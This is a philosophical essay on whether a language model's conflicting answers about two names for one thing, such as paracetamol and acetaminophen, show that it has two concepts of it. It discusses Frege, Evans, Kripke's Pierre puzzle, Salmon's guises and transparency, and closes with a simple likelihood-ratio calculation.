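# Inferring distinct concepts from a model's conflicting answers: the assumption of rationality and what happens when it fails

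## What does a consistency test infer from conflicting answers?

Many philosophers of mind use the word "concept" to mean a way of thinking of a thing or a property. Someone can have two concepts of one thing without knowing it. For example, a woman who has met her neighbour only in the lift, and knows a certain novelist only from books, may not know that they are the same person. She may then believe that the novelist is rich and deny that the neighbour is. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), a German mathematician and logician, have treated such conflicts as evidence of how many concepts a person has. The same reasoning seems as if it should work for a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce text of its own. In a consistency test, a researcher asks the model the same question about one thing under two descriptions and, if the answers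 conflict, concludes that the model has two concepts of that thing.

An attitude is a stance towards a claim, such as believing, denying or doubting it. Two expressions co-refer when they stand for the same thing, as "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege*, John learns the first name by reading *Huckleberry Finn* and the second by reading about nineteenth-century American authors, but never learns that the first is a pseudonym. He believes that Mark Twain wrote the book but may well not believe that Samuel Clemens did. If so, his attitudes conflict in the sense the test uses, because he affirms a claim under one expression and denies it, or declines to affirm it, under a co-referring one.

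We can start by treating a language model's answers as what it affirms and denies. Researchers can also measure the model's internal activity. A feature is a pattern in that activity, usually a direction in the space of the model's numerical states, that researchers take to represent something, such as a city or a drug.

### The morning star and the evening star

Frege started from a puzzle about identity. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for Venus, yet "the morning star is the evening star" was a discovery, while "the morning star is the morning star" is trivial. If a name contributed only the thing it stands for to a sentence, the two statements would give us the same information. Frege (1948), in *Sense and Reference*, the English version of an 1892 paper, answered that a name also has a sense, which contains the "mode of presentation" of the thing. In his geometrical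 example, lines a, b and c join the corners of a triangle to the midpoints of the opposite sides. All three meet in one point, so "the intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" pick out the same point in different ways, and someone who finds out that they coincide has learned something.

He then moved from names to whole sentences. What a sentence says he called a thought, meaning an objective content that several people can share, as opposed to anybody's private act of thinking. Take "The morning star is a body illuminated by the sun" and put "evening star" in place of "morning star". The planet is the same, so the truth of the sentence cannot change. The thought does change, Frege held, and his evidence takes one line: anyone ignorant of the identity "might hold the one thought to be true, the other false". A consistency test is that line turned into a procedure. (Frege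 himself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, reserved the word "concept" for a function from objects to truth or falsehood. The concepts at issue in a consistency test correspond to his senses.)

Frege's line needs a requirement that the person be rational, but doesn't contain one. A sufficiently confused person might hold a single thought both true and false at once, and we could infer nothing from that about how many thoughts there were. Elsewhere Frege gave a more careful rule, on which two sentences have the same content when anyone who recognises either as true must immediately recognise the other as true. Speaks, in *Individuating Fregean sense*, shows why even this rule needs limits on whose judgement counts. Even when two German sentences have exactly the same sense, someone who knows no German may be unsure whether they have the same truth value, and so may a German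 speaker who is drunk, exhausted or distracted. Speaks therefore restricts the rule to people who understand both sentences, are rational, and have reflected.

### The word "coherently"

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans put the proviso into the principle itself, which he called the Intuitive Criterion of Difference for thoughts. *Direct Reference, Cognitive Significance and Fregean Sense* (Branquinho 1992) paraphrases it as the claim that nobody can coherently take conflicting attitudes to the same thought. So if a rational subject can take conflicting attitudes to two sentences at one time, the sentences express different thoughts. Evans meant the criterion to apply to one subject at one time. Two people who disagree about Venus may be thinking the same thought, and so may one person before and after she changes her mind overnight.

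It would be easy to read "coherently" as a politeness. Branquinho, in *On the Individuation of Fregean Propositions*, separates two principles that show how much depends on it. Let p and q be thoughts, and let A(x, p, t) mean that subject x takes attitude A to p at time t. The weak principle is:

> If p = q, then for every A, x and t: A(x, p, t) if and only if A(x, q, t).

This is a truth of logic. If p and q are one thing, whatever holds of p holds of q, and that includes who believes it. Rationality does not come into it. But the weak principle also leaves an agent free to believe p and disbelieve p. Such an agent believes q and disbelieves q as well, and the principle holds. To get from conflict to difference one needs something stronger:

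> If a rational x could, at one time t, have both A(x, p, t) and B(x, q, t), where A and B are conflicting attitudes, then p ≠ q.

The strong principle fails without the word "rational", because if any agent contradicted itself by both accepting and rejecting the same thought, it would follow that the thought is distinct from itself.

The weak principle lets a tester conclude that p and q differ without assuming that x is rational, provided that x believes p and does not believe q. But a tester observes answers, and a refusal to say yes shows an absence of belief only on further assumptions, which philosophers have disputed. Branquinho gives the example of a Babylonian astronomer who dissents from "Hesperus is Phosphorus" (the Greek names for the evening and the morning star). Millians hold that a name contributes nothing to a thought except the thing it names. On the version of this view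 that Branquinho attributes to the philosopher Nathan Salmon, the astronomer does believe that Hesperus is Phosphorus, because he accepts the same content when it is presented as "Hesperus is Hesperus". He dissents because he does not recognise that content when it is presented as "Hesperus is Phosphorus".

Strict Millians also reject the strong principle. They allow that a rational astronomer can believe a thought under one guise and disbelieve the same thought under another. But a guise is a way of apprehending a content, so we can still count two ways of thinking of Venus, even if the Millian locates them outside the thought.

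Belief and disbelief plainly conflict, as do certainty and doubt. Believing something while also suspecting it sounds odd, but Branquinho does not count that as a conflict. A consistency test therefore works best with yes-or-no questions.

### From two answers to two concepts

With the proviso in place, the test is a short argument.

1. The agent affirms "a is F".
2. At the same time, it denies "b is F".
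3. A rational agent does not affirm and deny one thought at one time, and this agent is rational.
4. So, for this agent, the two sentences express two thoughts.
5. The sentences differ only in that one has "a" where the other has "b".
6. So the agent has two concepts, one that it expresses with "a" and one that it expresses with "b".

If "a" and "b" co-refer, these are two concepts of one thing.

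Most of the risk is in step 3, because it combines a general claim about rational agents with a particular claim about this one, and also assumes that the agent could tell if it were thinking the same thought twice. The move from step 4 to step 6 depends on thoughts having parts. Branquinho states the principle that if two distinct thoughts have the same structure and differ only in which constituent fills one position, then the constituents in that position are distinct. The thoughts must not differ in any other way. If "F" shifts its meaning between the two sentences, that shift may account for the difference in thought, and nothing follows about "a" and "b".

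The philosopher Gabriel Segal states a principle of this kind for concepts. Alex Buckley (2004), in *Social Externalism, Segal and Contradictory Intuitions*, discusses it through a medical case. Alf does not know that "arthritis" means inflammation of the joints. He says that he has arthritis in his thigh but denies that he has an inflammation of the joint there. Alf is rational, so by Segal's principle he has two concepts where a doctor has one. On the opposing view, Alf expresses the doctors' concept with both phrases, whatever he believes about his thigh, because he is a competent speaker who would defer to doctors. Buckley suggests a way to keep both intuitions, using the philosopher Tyler Burge's distinction between a word's meaning in the public language and the explanation an individual speaker would give of it. On this suggestion, Segal's principle is plausible for the speaker's explanation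 but not for the public meaning. A consistency test is therefore about the agent's own understanding, and can find two concepts even when the agent's words are synonyms in the public language.

The conflict is also only evidence that two thoughts are distinct. A rational subject can take different attitudes to them because they are already distinct, and Branquinho is explicit that the conflicting attitudes do not make them so.

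Conflicting answers from a rational agent show that it has distinct concepts, but matching answers don't show that it has only one. Someone who has learned that the morning star is the evening star will give matching answers about both, and may still think of Venus in two ways, connected by a belief that they are the same planet. Branquinho gives the example of "1038 + 3456 = 4494" and "(1039 − 1) + 3456 = 4494". Any rational person who grasps both and accepts one seems bound to accept the other, yet the second thought contains a subtraction that the first lacks. Speaks mentions a further difficulty with treating agreement as sameness. If every reflective person who understands two sentences can see that both are true, no such person will be unsure whether the sentences have the same truth value, however different their subjects.

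### Paracetamol and acetaminophen

Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the British and American names for the same common painkiller. Suppose a language model answers yes when asked whether paracetamol can damage the liver, and no when asked the same of acetaminophen. The correct answer is yes, because an overdose can destroy the liver. Here "a" and "b" are the two names, and "F" is "can damage the liver". If the model is rational in the sense of step 3, it has two concepts of the drug. The criterion applies to kinds of substance, such as drugs, as well as to single objects, such as Frege's stars. Branquinho, for example, counts "water is wet" and "H2O is wet" as expressing different thoughts.

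The choice of question matters because some answers depend on the country. If the tester asks how many tablets a supermarket may sell in one pack, the model may give a British answer under the British name and an American answer under the American one. Both could be right, since the countries have different rules. Step 5 then fails because "F" implicitly refers to a different country in each answer.

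The tester also has to decide what "the same time" means, since the two questions will usually go to the model in separate conversations. The natural reading is that nobody retrains or otherwise alters the model in between. Branquinho argues that the criterion can apply across time as long as the subject keeps the earlier attitude and does not change her mind. An unaltered model has learned nothing new between conversations, but this doesn't show that it keeps a settled attitude from one to the next.

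Speaks raises a deeper worry about how far the result generalises. A tester wants to conclude something about how the model thinks when it meets "paracetamol" in general, beyond the sentences it answered, and so needs a rule for which other occurrences of the word count as the same. Spelling is not enough, as an example of Saul Kripke's shows. Peter hears the name "Paderewski" once for a pianist and once for a statesman, and does not realise that they are the same man, so he has two concepts for one spelling. Speaks argues that the rule must itself guarantee sameness of sense, or the criterion will yield the absurd result that a sentence differs in sense from itself. The test of difference therefore relies on a prior test of sameness, which he doubts anyone can supply. A cautious tester can limit the conclusion to the two sentences the model answered, but this is a much smaller result.

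An interpreter, someone who tries to work out what a model's internal states stand for, has practical reasons to want to know how many concepts lie behind conflicting answers. In Branquinho's example, an accountant in Lisbon knows his colleague Fernando Pessoa and has also met the poet Alvaro Campos, who is Pessoa in disguise. The accountant knows that Campos wrote a certain ode but cannot infer that his colleague did. A model with two concepts of one drug might likewise learn of a danger under one name and fail to apply it under the other. If the model is rational, telling it that both names refer to the same drug should then make its answers consistent. If it had only one concept and contradicted itself, that information may have no effect. The number of concepts also matters for monitoring. An interpreter who sets an alarm for when a paracetamol feature becomes active will miss cases in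 which the model represents the drug through a second concept with its own feature.

This is why it is appealing to run the test on features directly. Suppose an interpreter has found two features that both become active on text about this painkiller. The interpreter now asks a question that uses neither word, such as "Can the drug in this box damage the liver?" The interpreter raises the activity of one feature while the model answers, then lowers it, raises the other and asks again. The model says yes the first time and no the second. If the model is rational, and if the two trials differ only in which feature was active, the same argument applies and the two features correspond to two concepts. This version is a reconstruction that replaces the sentences and names in Evans's criterion with features, and it does not reproduce a protocol from a published experiment.

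The substitution makes two of the steps harder to defend. First, raising a feature may push the model towards "no" on every question, in which case the second answer expresses no attitude to the drug. The interpreter can check for this by asking about other drugs and about non-medical claims under the same interference. Second, it is harder to tell what a feature stands for. A model's use of a name gives some evidence of how it understands the name, but nobody uses a feature to say anything, and the interpreter supplies its label. A feature labelled "acetaminophen" might track the drug or the American word for it. If a model had one concept of the drug but a separate feature for each of its names, an interpreter who took each feature for a concept of the drug would wrongly count two concepts.

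## What must be true of an agent for the inference to hold?

A tester who infers two concepts from an agent's conflicting answers assumes that the agent is rational. "Rational" here covers at least four assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

- Single subject: one agent holds both attitudes at one time.
- Understanding: the agent understands both sentences and answers sincerely.
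- Consistency: the agent does not take conflicting attitudes to one thought when it can see that it is one thought.
- Transparency: the agent can tell, by reflection alone, whether it is using one concept twice or two concepts.

Consistency rules out conflicting attitudes to one thought only when the agent can see that it is one thought, because we normally mean nothing stronger when we call a person consistent. But the test needs an agent that would never take conflicting attitudes to one thought, even when it can't see that the thought is the same. A consistent agent meets this stronger requirement if it is also transparent, meaning that it can always tell when it is thinking the same thought again, and if it reflects enough to check.

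Imagine a pharmacist who has a single concept of paracetamol, which she expresses with either of the drug's names. She can still give conflicting answers about whether it can damage the liver. She might say no of paracetamol on Monday, read about overdoses that evening, and say yes of acetaminophen on Tuesday. Or she might share the shop's email account with a colleague who disagrees with her, so that the two answers come from two people. In both cases the single-subject assumption fails. (Something like the shared account is a live possibility for a language model, since separate runs of one model may not hold the same beliefs.)

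The understanding condition fails if she says no to one of the questions because she misheard "can damage the liver" as "will damage the liver". The sincerity condition fails if she says no because her employer sells the drug as acetaminophen and has told her to reassure customers.

Consistency fails if she contradicts herself. She believes what she read in her textbook about overdoses, but having taken the drug for years, she also believes it is harmless, and she gives whichever answer comes to mind first. Some philosophers would say she keeps the two beliefs in separate stores, a view called fragmentation. Either way, the drug's two names don't explain her conflicting answers.

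A failure of transparency is harder to illustrate, because we have to imagine someone who uses one concept twice and cannot discover this by reflecting. *Illogical Belief* (Salmon, 1989) describes a man called Sasha who learns the words "ketchup" and "catsup" from the labels on bottles. People around him happen to put "catsup" on their eggs at breakfast and "ketchup" on their hamburgers at lunch. Sasha concludes that these are two similar condiments, and he says that ketchup is a sandwich condiment and catsup is not. The words are exact synonyms. If Sasha's concept is whatever the word means in the public language, then he has one concept and has affirmed and denied the same thought, and he could not discover this by reflecting. We could also say that he has two concepts, because he thinks of the condiment in two ways. Much of the philosophical literature on this question comes from a more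 elaborate example about a Frenchman.

### Pierre in London

Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, makes explicit two principles behind the way we ordinarily work out what people believe from what they say. By the disquotation principle, a normal speaker of English who sincerely assents to "London is pretty" after reflection believes that London is pretty, and the same goes for other sentences. A normal speaker uses the words in the standard way, reflection excludes slips and momentary confusion, and sincerity excludes lying, acting and irony. These conditions are close to the assumption of understanding above. By the translation principle, a translation of a true sentence into another language is true in that language.

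Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears about a distant city called "Londres" and comes to say "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Disquotation in French, followed by translation, implies that he believes that London is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English from neighbours who know no French, and says "London is not pretty". Disquotation in English implies that he believes that London is not pretty. He still stands by what he said in French, because he assumes that Londres is some other, more attractive place.

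Kripke goes through the four possible verdicts on what Pierre now believes.

1. Pierre believes only that London is not pretty. In that case he has either given up the belief he had in France or never had it. But he vigorously repeats everything he ever said in French. And if his later move could show that he never had the belief, then we could not say what anyone who speaks only French believes until we knew whether that person would emigrate.
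2. Pierre believes only that London is pretty. But apart from his French past he is just like his neighbours, and when they say that London is not pretty we take them to believe it. If an electric shock erased everything he learned in France, we would have to say the same of him. Kripke thinks that a shock that destroys memories cannot give anyone a new belief, so Pierre must have had the belief already.
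3. Pierre believes neither. This verdict inherits the difficulties of the previous two.
4. Pierre believes both, and so has contradictory beliefs.

Kripke also rejects the last verdict, and his reason matters most for the test. We can suppose that Pierre is a leading logician who would never let contradictory beliefs pass. Anyone with contradictory beliefs can in principle notice and correct them, which is why we censure people who contradict themselves more than people who are merely wrong. But Pierre cannot find his mistake by logic alone. He "lacks information, not logical acumen", so Kripke concludes that it would be incorrect to convict him of inconsistency. This argument relies on transparency, although Kripke doesn't use the word. He infers that Pierre's beliefs contain no contradiction because Pierre could not discover one by reflecting.

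A variant makes the same point with an inference. Suppose that in France Pierre had said only that if New York is pretty, London is too. In England he says that London is not pretty. It follows that New York is not pretty, but Pierre can't draw that conclusion without committing a fallacy as long as he thinks that "Londres" and "London" may name different cities.

In another variant, the person describing Pierre contradicts himself, but Pierre does not. Kripke states a stronger disquotation principle, on which a speaker who isn't reticent will be disposed to assent to a sentence if and only if he believes what it expresses. Suppose Pierre has no opinion in English about whether London is pretty. By this principle, his failure to assent in English shows that he does not believe that London is pretty, while his assent in French shows that he does. A tester who treats every refusal to say yes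 as an absence of belief would reach the same kind of contradiction.

Kripke needs only what he calls a "modicum of logicality" to use a "no" as evidence that someone lacks the corresponding belief. This means that after reflection the person does not believe both a claim and its direct negation, though they may still hold several beliefs that together entail a less obvious contradiction. The consistency assumption in the test can be equally modest, provided that the tester asks about one simple claim and does not rely on the agent to work out distant consequences.

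Kripke does not settle whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. He concludes that cases like Pierre's strain our normal practice of ascribing beliefs, "perhaps to the point of breakdown". This is awkward for a consistency test, which is designed to find such cases. Kripke grants that we can describe the facts completely in other terms: Pierre believes that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not, and he does not realise that they are one city. Kripke rightly insists that this description does not answer his question. But it may be enough for the tester, who wants to know how many ways of thinking of London Pierre has, to which the natural answer is two.

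### What makes them two?

Kripke shows that differences in the information Pierre associates with the two names cannot be the general explanation of why he has two concepts. In the original case, Pierre connects one name with travellers' tales and the other with the dismal streets around him. But suppose he has never seen the city. He has learned in French that Londres is the capital of Angleterre and contains le Palais de Buckingham, and in English that London is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace. He associates the same properties with both names, and believes in each case that only one city has them. He can still think the names refer to two cities, if he also thinks that Angleterre and England are different countries and that le Palais de Buckingham and Buckingham Palace are different palaces.

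Comparing what a model associates with each name therefore cannot replace the test as a way to find out how many concepts the model has. A model might give the same description of paracetamol and acetaminophen and still not connect them.

Kripke extends the puzzle from names of cities and people to names of natural kinds. An English speaker may learn "furze" and "gorse" separately and wonder whether they are the same kind of shrub, which they are. Such a speaker could assent to a claim about furze and refuse to assent to the same claim about gorse. Names for drugs seem to work the same way. But Kripke treats "doctor" and "physician" differently. Someone who assents to "Jones is a doctor" and not to "Jones is a physician" either doesn't understand one of the words normally or could correct himself if he thought about it. Until he does, we can't use his assent to work out what he believes.

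It is not obvious where to draw this line. By Kripke's standard for "doctor" and "physician", Sasha arguably doesn't fully understand "ketchup", since he thinks that something could be ketchup without being catsup. Salmon replies that Sasha learned the word much as nearly everyone else did, from the stuff itself. He asks why, if Sasha misunderstands "ketchup", Lois Lane does not misunderstand "Superman" when she fails to realise that Superman is her colleague Clark Kent. If understanding two words for the same thing required knowing that they co-refer, conflicting answers would always show a failure of understanding, and a tester could never use them to count concepts. So the test needs a standard of understanding that an agent can meet without that knowledge.

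### One name and two concepts

Kripke calls it a desperate measure to resolve Pierre's case by denying that "London" correctly translates "Londres", since "Londres" is the French name for London. The denial would not remove the puzzle anyway, because he can produce it with one name in one language. His example is Peter, who does not realise that Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman are one man. Peter assents to "Paderewski had musical talent" when he has the pianist in mind. Because he doubts that politicians have musical ability, he assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent" when he has the statesman in mind. The disquotation principle alone then implies that Peter has contradictory beliefs.

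We might say that Peter speaks a slightly different dialect, in which "Paderewski" is ambiguous. Kripke replies in a note that this only restates the puzzle. Before Peter heard of the politician, we could report his beliefs by repeating his words. We can still do this for what he says about the politician if we ignore the pianist. Deciding whether we can now translate his dialect into ours is as hard as deciding what he believes.

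The Paderewski case is in one way harder for a consistency test than Pierre's. Inferring two concepts from two answers required a pair of sentences that differ in one expression, but Peter's sentences contain the same name. A tester who counts concepts by counting words will record a contradiction and conclude that Peter has one concept. To find the second, the tester would have to notice that Peter says yes when the conversation is about music and no when it is about politics. A language model that answers one question differently in different contexts might likewise have two concepts under one word, or it might just be inconsistent.

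Peter's failures of inference are another kind of evidence that he has two concepts. *Contradictory Belief and Epistemic Closure Principles* (Frances, 1999) gives a similar case in which Peter has heard of a philosopher of mathematics called Hellman and a pianist called Hellman, who are the same man. Peter knows that if Hellman lives in Minneapolis, then the city has a philosopher of mathematics. He also knows that Hellman lives in Minneapolis, but he learned this about the pianist. He doesn't conclude that the city has a philosopher of mathematics, and he firmly believes that it has none. Both premises contain the same name, and he would have drawn the conclusion at once if he had connected them. This evidence also depends on the agent being consistent, since a careless reasoner fails to draw conclusions too.

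Frances holds that Peter has contradictory beliefs and is still as rational as anyone realistically gets. The problem arose outside his mind, and he neglected no check he could have made by introspection. On this view, we have to give up the principle that a fully rational person never reflectively believes both a claim and its negation. That principle is very close to the rationality premise, so if Frances is right, the test cannot use the premise in its usual form.

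### Salmon's reply to Kripke

Salmon also accepts the verdict that Kripke rejects. In his view Pierre believes that London is pretty and believes that London is not pretty, and he is rational in spite of it. Salmon is a Millian, so for him "London is pretty" and "Londres est jolie" express a single proposition. He explains Pierre's behaviour by adding a third element to belief. Let BEL(A, p, g) mean that agent A agrees to proposition p when taking it by way of guise g. Then:

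> A believes p if and only if there is some guise g by which A is familiar with p, and BEL(A, p, g).

An agent A believes p if A agrees to it under at least one guise, even if A does not agree to it under another. Salmon says that A withholds belief from p if A is familiar with p under some guise and does not agree to it under that guise. So A can both believe p and withhold belief from it, as long as two guises are involved. Pierre agrees that London is pretty when he meets the proposition in French and disagrees when he meets it in English. This description of him is not contradictory, because withholding belief is different from failing to believe, and his refusal to assent in English shows only that he withholds belief.

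This explains what goes wrong in the variant where the person describing Pierre, rather than Pierre, ends up in contradiction. In *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Salmon shows that the stronger disquotation principle cannot be true in every case, given the facts of Kripke's story and the translation principle. He keeps the weaker principle, that assent shows belief, but rejects the idea that a lack of assent shows a lack of belief. A tester can therefore infer more from an explicit "no" than from a refusal to answer.

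Kripke's objection was that a logician would notice a contradiction among his own beliefs. Salmon breaks the objection into steps. Pierre can see that he believes that London is pretty, and he can see that this proposition contradicts the proposition that London is not pretty. The objection also requires that he can combine these facts and see that he has two contradictory beliefs. That does not follow, because Pierre knows one of the facts under his French guise and the other under his English guise. Similarly, the woman from the lift may know that her neighbour lives upstairs and that the novelist has won a prize, but she cannot conclude that a prizewinner lives upstairs. Pierre fails to recognise a proposition as well as a city.

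Salmon treats the New York variant the same way. Many philosophers would accept that a rational person who believes something, sees that it has a simple consequence, and thinks the matter over will either come to believe the consequence or give up the original belief. Salmon takes Pierre to be a counterexample. He suggests a weaker principle, which applies only if the person also recognises that what they believe is the same thing that has the consequence.

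Salmon's position has odd results. Pierre would assent to the mixed French and English sentence "Londres est jolie, but London is not pretty", so Salmon says that he believes the conjunction that London is pretty and London is not pretty. But Pierre does not believe that London has the property of being both pretty and not pretty. Salmon has to treat the conjunction and the attribution of that property as different propositions, although each follows from the other.

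In his later paper Salmon also argues that anyone who accepts the ordinary descriptions of Pierre must accept that Pierre has contradictory beliefs. He defines a normal speaker as one who takes each ordinary sentence of the language to express the proposition it actually expresses, and sincere assent as assent that comes from believing the proposition one takes the sentence to express. These definitions imply that Pierre believes what he says in both languages. Contradicting oneself usually violates even lenient standards of reasoning, but Salmon says that in Pierre's circumstances the violation is "completely excused". The derivation is valid, but it assumes that the French sentence expresses for Pierre exactly what its English translation expresses. A Fregean who thinks that Pierre attaches a different sense to each name will deny this.

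### Do guises do the work of concepts?

Salmon leaves open what guises are, but he gives a rule for counting them. By definition, if a fully rational believer takes conflicting attitudes to propositions p and q, then the believer takes p and q in different ways, even if p and q are the same proposition. This is the criterion of difference applied to guises instead of thoughts, so a tester who questioned Pierre would count two whether she followed Frege or Salmon. Salmon reports in a footnote that the critic Steven Wagner found his kind of reply too reminiscent of Frege's own account.

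If the tester defines concepts as ways of thinking of a thing, she can call guises concepts and still make the inference. But a guise need not determine what a thought is about, as a Fregean sense is supposed to. Salmon supposes that two people with identical brains could encounter different objects and take them in the same way. So the tester would have to establish by other means that two guises are guises of one thing. This is easy with two well-known names for a drug, but could be difficult with two features if she has only an interpreter's labels for them.

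A more serious problem affects the step from two thoughts to two concepts. Salmon discusses Stephen Schiffer's example of Floyd, who knows that Clark Kent is Superman. Floyd says that Lois Lane realises that Superman is Superman but doesn't realise that Clark Kent is Superman. For Salmon, what Lois is said to realise is the same proposition in both cases. Floyd therefore takes conflicting attitudes to a single proposition, and if he is rational he must be taking it in two ways. Yet he doesn't mistake Superman for two men. Salmon adds that he never claimed that the way someone takes a proposition consists only of the ways they take its parts. If it doesn't, we can't infer that an agent who takes a proposition in two ways also takes the thing it is about in two ways. The inference may be safer for plain questions about a drug, since Floyd's sentences concern what somebody else realises, but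 the tester would need an argument for that.

Salmon also builds a form of transparency into guises. In a footnote, he requires that someone who meets an object several times, and each time takes it for a new object or isn't sure, takes it in a new way each time. This protects the inference, because nobody can fail to recognise an object while using a single guise of it. But it also makes guises easy to multiply. Someone who sees the same fox in her garden on five nights and assumes that there are five foxes has five guises of it. By the same rule, a model that failed to connect five descriptions of a drug would have five guises of it, even if the same internal feature became active for all five. So an interpreter who expects concepts to correspond to lasting parts of the model can't assume that guises correspond to such parts.

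### The dispute over transparency

The philosopher Paul Boghossian uses "transparency" for the thesis that a thinker must be able to know a priori whether two of their thoughts have the same content or different contents. He counts knowledge as a priori when it does not depend on experience of the outside world, so introspection is allowed. He uses cases like Pierre's to argue that the thesis matters. When contents are not transparent, a thinker who seems fully rational and only lacks some information about the world is judged irrational. This is a bad result if we want to use the contents of people's thoughts to judge how well they reason.

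The inference from conflicting answers to distinct concepts depends on transparency of sameness, the agent's ability to tell when it is using the same concept twice. Without this ability, an agent could affirm and deny the same thought without any error in reasoning, and the tester would count two concepts where there was one.

A failure of transparency of difference leads to the opposite mistake. The usual examples depend on externalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) defines as the view that a thinker's environment partly determines the content of a thought. For example, a woman grows up in the United States, where the bird called a robin lays blue eggs. She moves to Britain, where "robin" means a smaller bird, and over the years she comes to use the word as her neighbours do, without ever noticing that the birds are different. When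 she sees a British robin, she remembers that robins lay blue eggs and concludes that this bird does too. On an externalist view, her old memories are about one species and her present remarks are about another, so her argument equivocates between two concepts that she cannot tell apart. A tester who asked her about both birds would get matching answers and might conclude that she had one concept. Boghossian takes externalism to threaten the idea that we have privileged access to our own minds, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Content and Justification*, a review of his collected papers.

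Boghossian later applies a restricted form of transparency to concepts, holding that when introspection is working normally, we can know whether any two present, occurrent thoughts use the same concepts. An occurrent thought is one the thinker is actually having, rather than one stored in memory. If a tester asks about paracetamol in one conversation and acetaminophen in another, the agent may never have both thoughts at once, so Boghossian's thesis doesn't guarantee that it could have compared them. The tester could ask both questions together, but the first answer might then influence the second, and the agent might give matching answers only because the questions looked alike. The thesis also requires introspection to be working normally. We have some idea of what that means for people, but a tester can't assume that a language model can introspect at all.

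Other philosophers deny that thinkers need transparency. Ruth Millikan, who defends a form of externalism, holds that our warrant for treating two thoughts as thoughts of the same thing comes from experience. On her view, we learn to recognise things, and sometimes we get it wrong. Åsa Wikforss's *The insignificance of transparency* (2015) also argues against the need for transparency.

One can resist Boghossian's argument without being an externalist about everything. The argument assumes that contradictory beliefs make a person irrational. Kripke supported this by pointing out that we blame people who contradict themselves, but such blame seems fair only if they could have found the contradiction. If Pierre could not have found his, we can say with Salmon and Frances that he is inconsistent but blameless. A thinker's rationality would then depend on how it handles the sameness and difference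 it can recognise, and contents would not need to be transparent.

This reply clears Pierre of irrationality, but once we allow blameless contradictions, an agent's good reasoning no longer guarantees that its conflicting answers express different thoughts. Salmon can still count guises, because he stipulates transparency of sameness for them. Someone who rejects transparency for concepts as well, and offers nothing like guises, can conclude only that the agent failed to recognise something. To find out whether it had one concept or two, the tester would need other evidence, such as how the agent acquired the words or what happens inside it when it uses them.

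The disagreement is partly about what we want concepts for. If we count concepts by what an agent recognises as the same, then almost by definition the agent can tell when two of its thoughts use the same concept (transparency of sameness), and the test is sound. But an agent can mistake one concept for two if we count by public meaning, or by what in the world its thoughts derive from. A tester who wants to predict whether a model will apply a warning about paracetamol to acetaminophen has reason to count by recognition, because a model that doesn't recognise them as the same drug won't apply the warning, whatever the words' public meaning.

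Telling the agent that the two names co-refer would not settle whether it had one concept or two. When Pierre learns that Londres is London, he will give up one of his two claims, which shows that he was not knowingly contradicting himself. But philosophers who accept transparency and those who reject it both expect him to change his mind. Those who accept it will say that he has connected two concepts, while those who reject it can say that he has recognised that he had only one.

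## Why does the inference fail when the agent is inconsistent?

An agent may contradict itself even if it can always tell when it is using the same concept twice. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it can answer the same question yes in one run and no in the next.

We call an agent coherent if it doesn't contradict itself. The model in the earlier example says that paracetamol can damage the liver but denies that acetaminophen can. At least three explanations fit these answers.

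- Two concepts, coherent model: under one concept the model believes that the drug can damage the liver, under the other it believes that the drug cannot, and it reports both beliefs correctly.
- One concept, incoherent model: one of the answers is a slip, or the model has conflicting attitudes to a single thought.
- Two concepts, incoherent model: the model believes under both concepts that the drug can damage the liver, but it slipped when the tester asked about acetaminophen.

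A model may give conflicting answers because it has two concepts, or because it has one concept and applied it inconsistently. Either explanation accounts for the answers, so the tester can't use the answers alone to choose between them. Assuming that the model is rational only rules out the one-concept explanation in advance. If the model has two concepts but its answers conflict because it made a mistake, a tester who infers two concepts is right by luck, since a model with one concept could have made the same mistake.

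### How much is one conflict worth?

The tester can still measure how strongly a conflict favours two concepts over one, usually with the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the conflict if there are two concepts, divided by its probability if there is one. A ratio of 10 means the conflict is ten times as probable with two concepts, while a ratio of 1 means it favours neither hypothesis.

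The following calculation relies on invented assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple.

1. The model has an underlying attitude, yes or no, to each question under each concept it has.
2. Each answer reverses the underlying attitude with probability e, independently of the other answer.
3. If the model has two concepts of the drug, its attitudes under them are opposed on half of the questions that the tester might ask.

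With one concept, the two answers conflict when exactly one of them is a reversal, which has probability 2e(1 − e).

With two concepts, there are two ways to get a conflict. If the attitudes are opposed, the answers conflict unless exactly one is a reversal. If the attitudes match, the answers conflict only when exactly one is a reversal. Since each case is equally likely, the probability of a conflict is:

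> ½[1 − 2e(1 − e)] + ½[2e(1 − e)] = ½

Under these assumptions, errors in a model with two concepts create as many conflicts as they remove, so its answers conflict half the time whatever the error rate e. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / [2e(1 − e)].

The tester finds her new odds on two concepts by multiplying the ratio by the odds she gave them before she saw the answers. If she started with even odds, her new odds equal the ratio.

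| Error probability e | Chance of conflict with one concept | Likelihood ratio for two concepts | Probability of two concepts after a conflict, from even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 2% | 25 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 5.3 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |

A conflict is good evidence of two concepts when e = 0.01, but barely any evidence when e = 0.2. When e = 0.5, it is no evidence, because the model's answers are effectively random.

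Of the 61% in the third row, 20 percentage points come from cases in which the model has two concepts but the same attitude under both, and the conflict is just a slip. After seeing one conflict from such a model, the tester should therefore be only about 41% confident that it has opposed attitudes under two concepts.

Even odds may be too high a starting point for two concepts, because a model's training text probably includes many statements that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. A tester might instead start with odds of one to nine. After one conflict, her probability for two concepts would be about 74% if e is 0.01 but only 15% if e is 0.2. The third assumption also favors two concepts too much, since someone with two concepts of a drug could easily have learned most of the same facts under each. If the attitudes are opposed on only a tenth of the questions, the ratio falls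 from 25 to about 6 at e = 0.01, and from 1.6 to 1.1 at e = 0.2.

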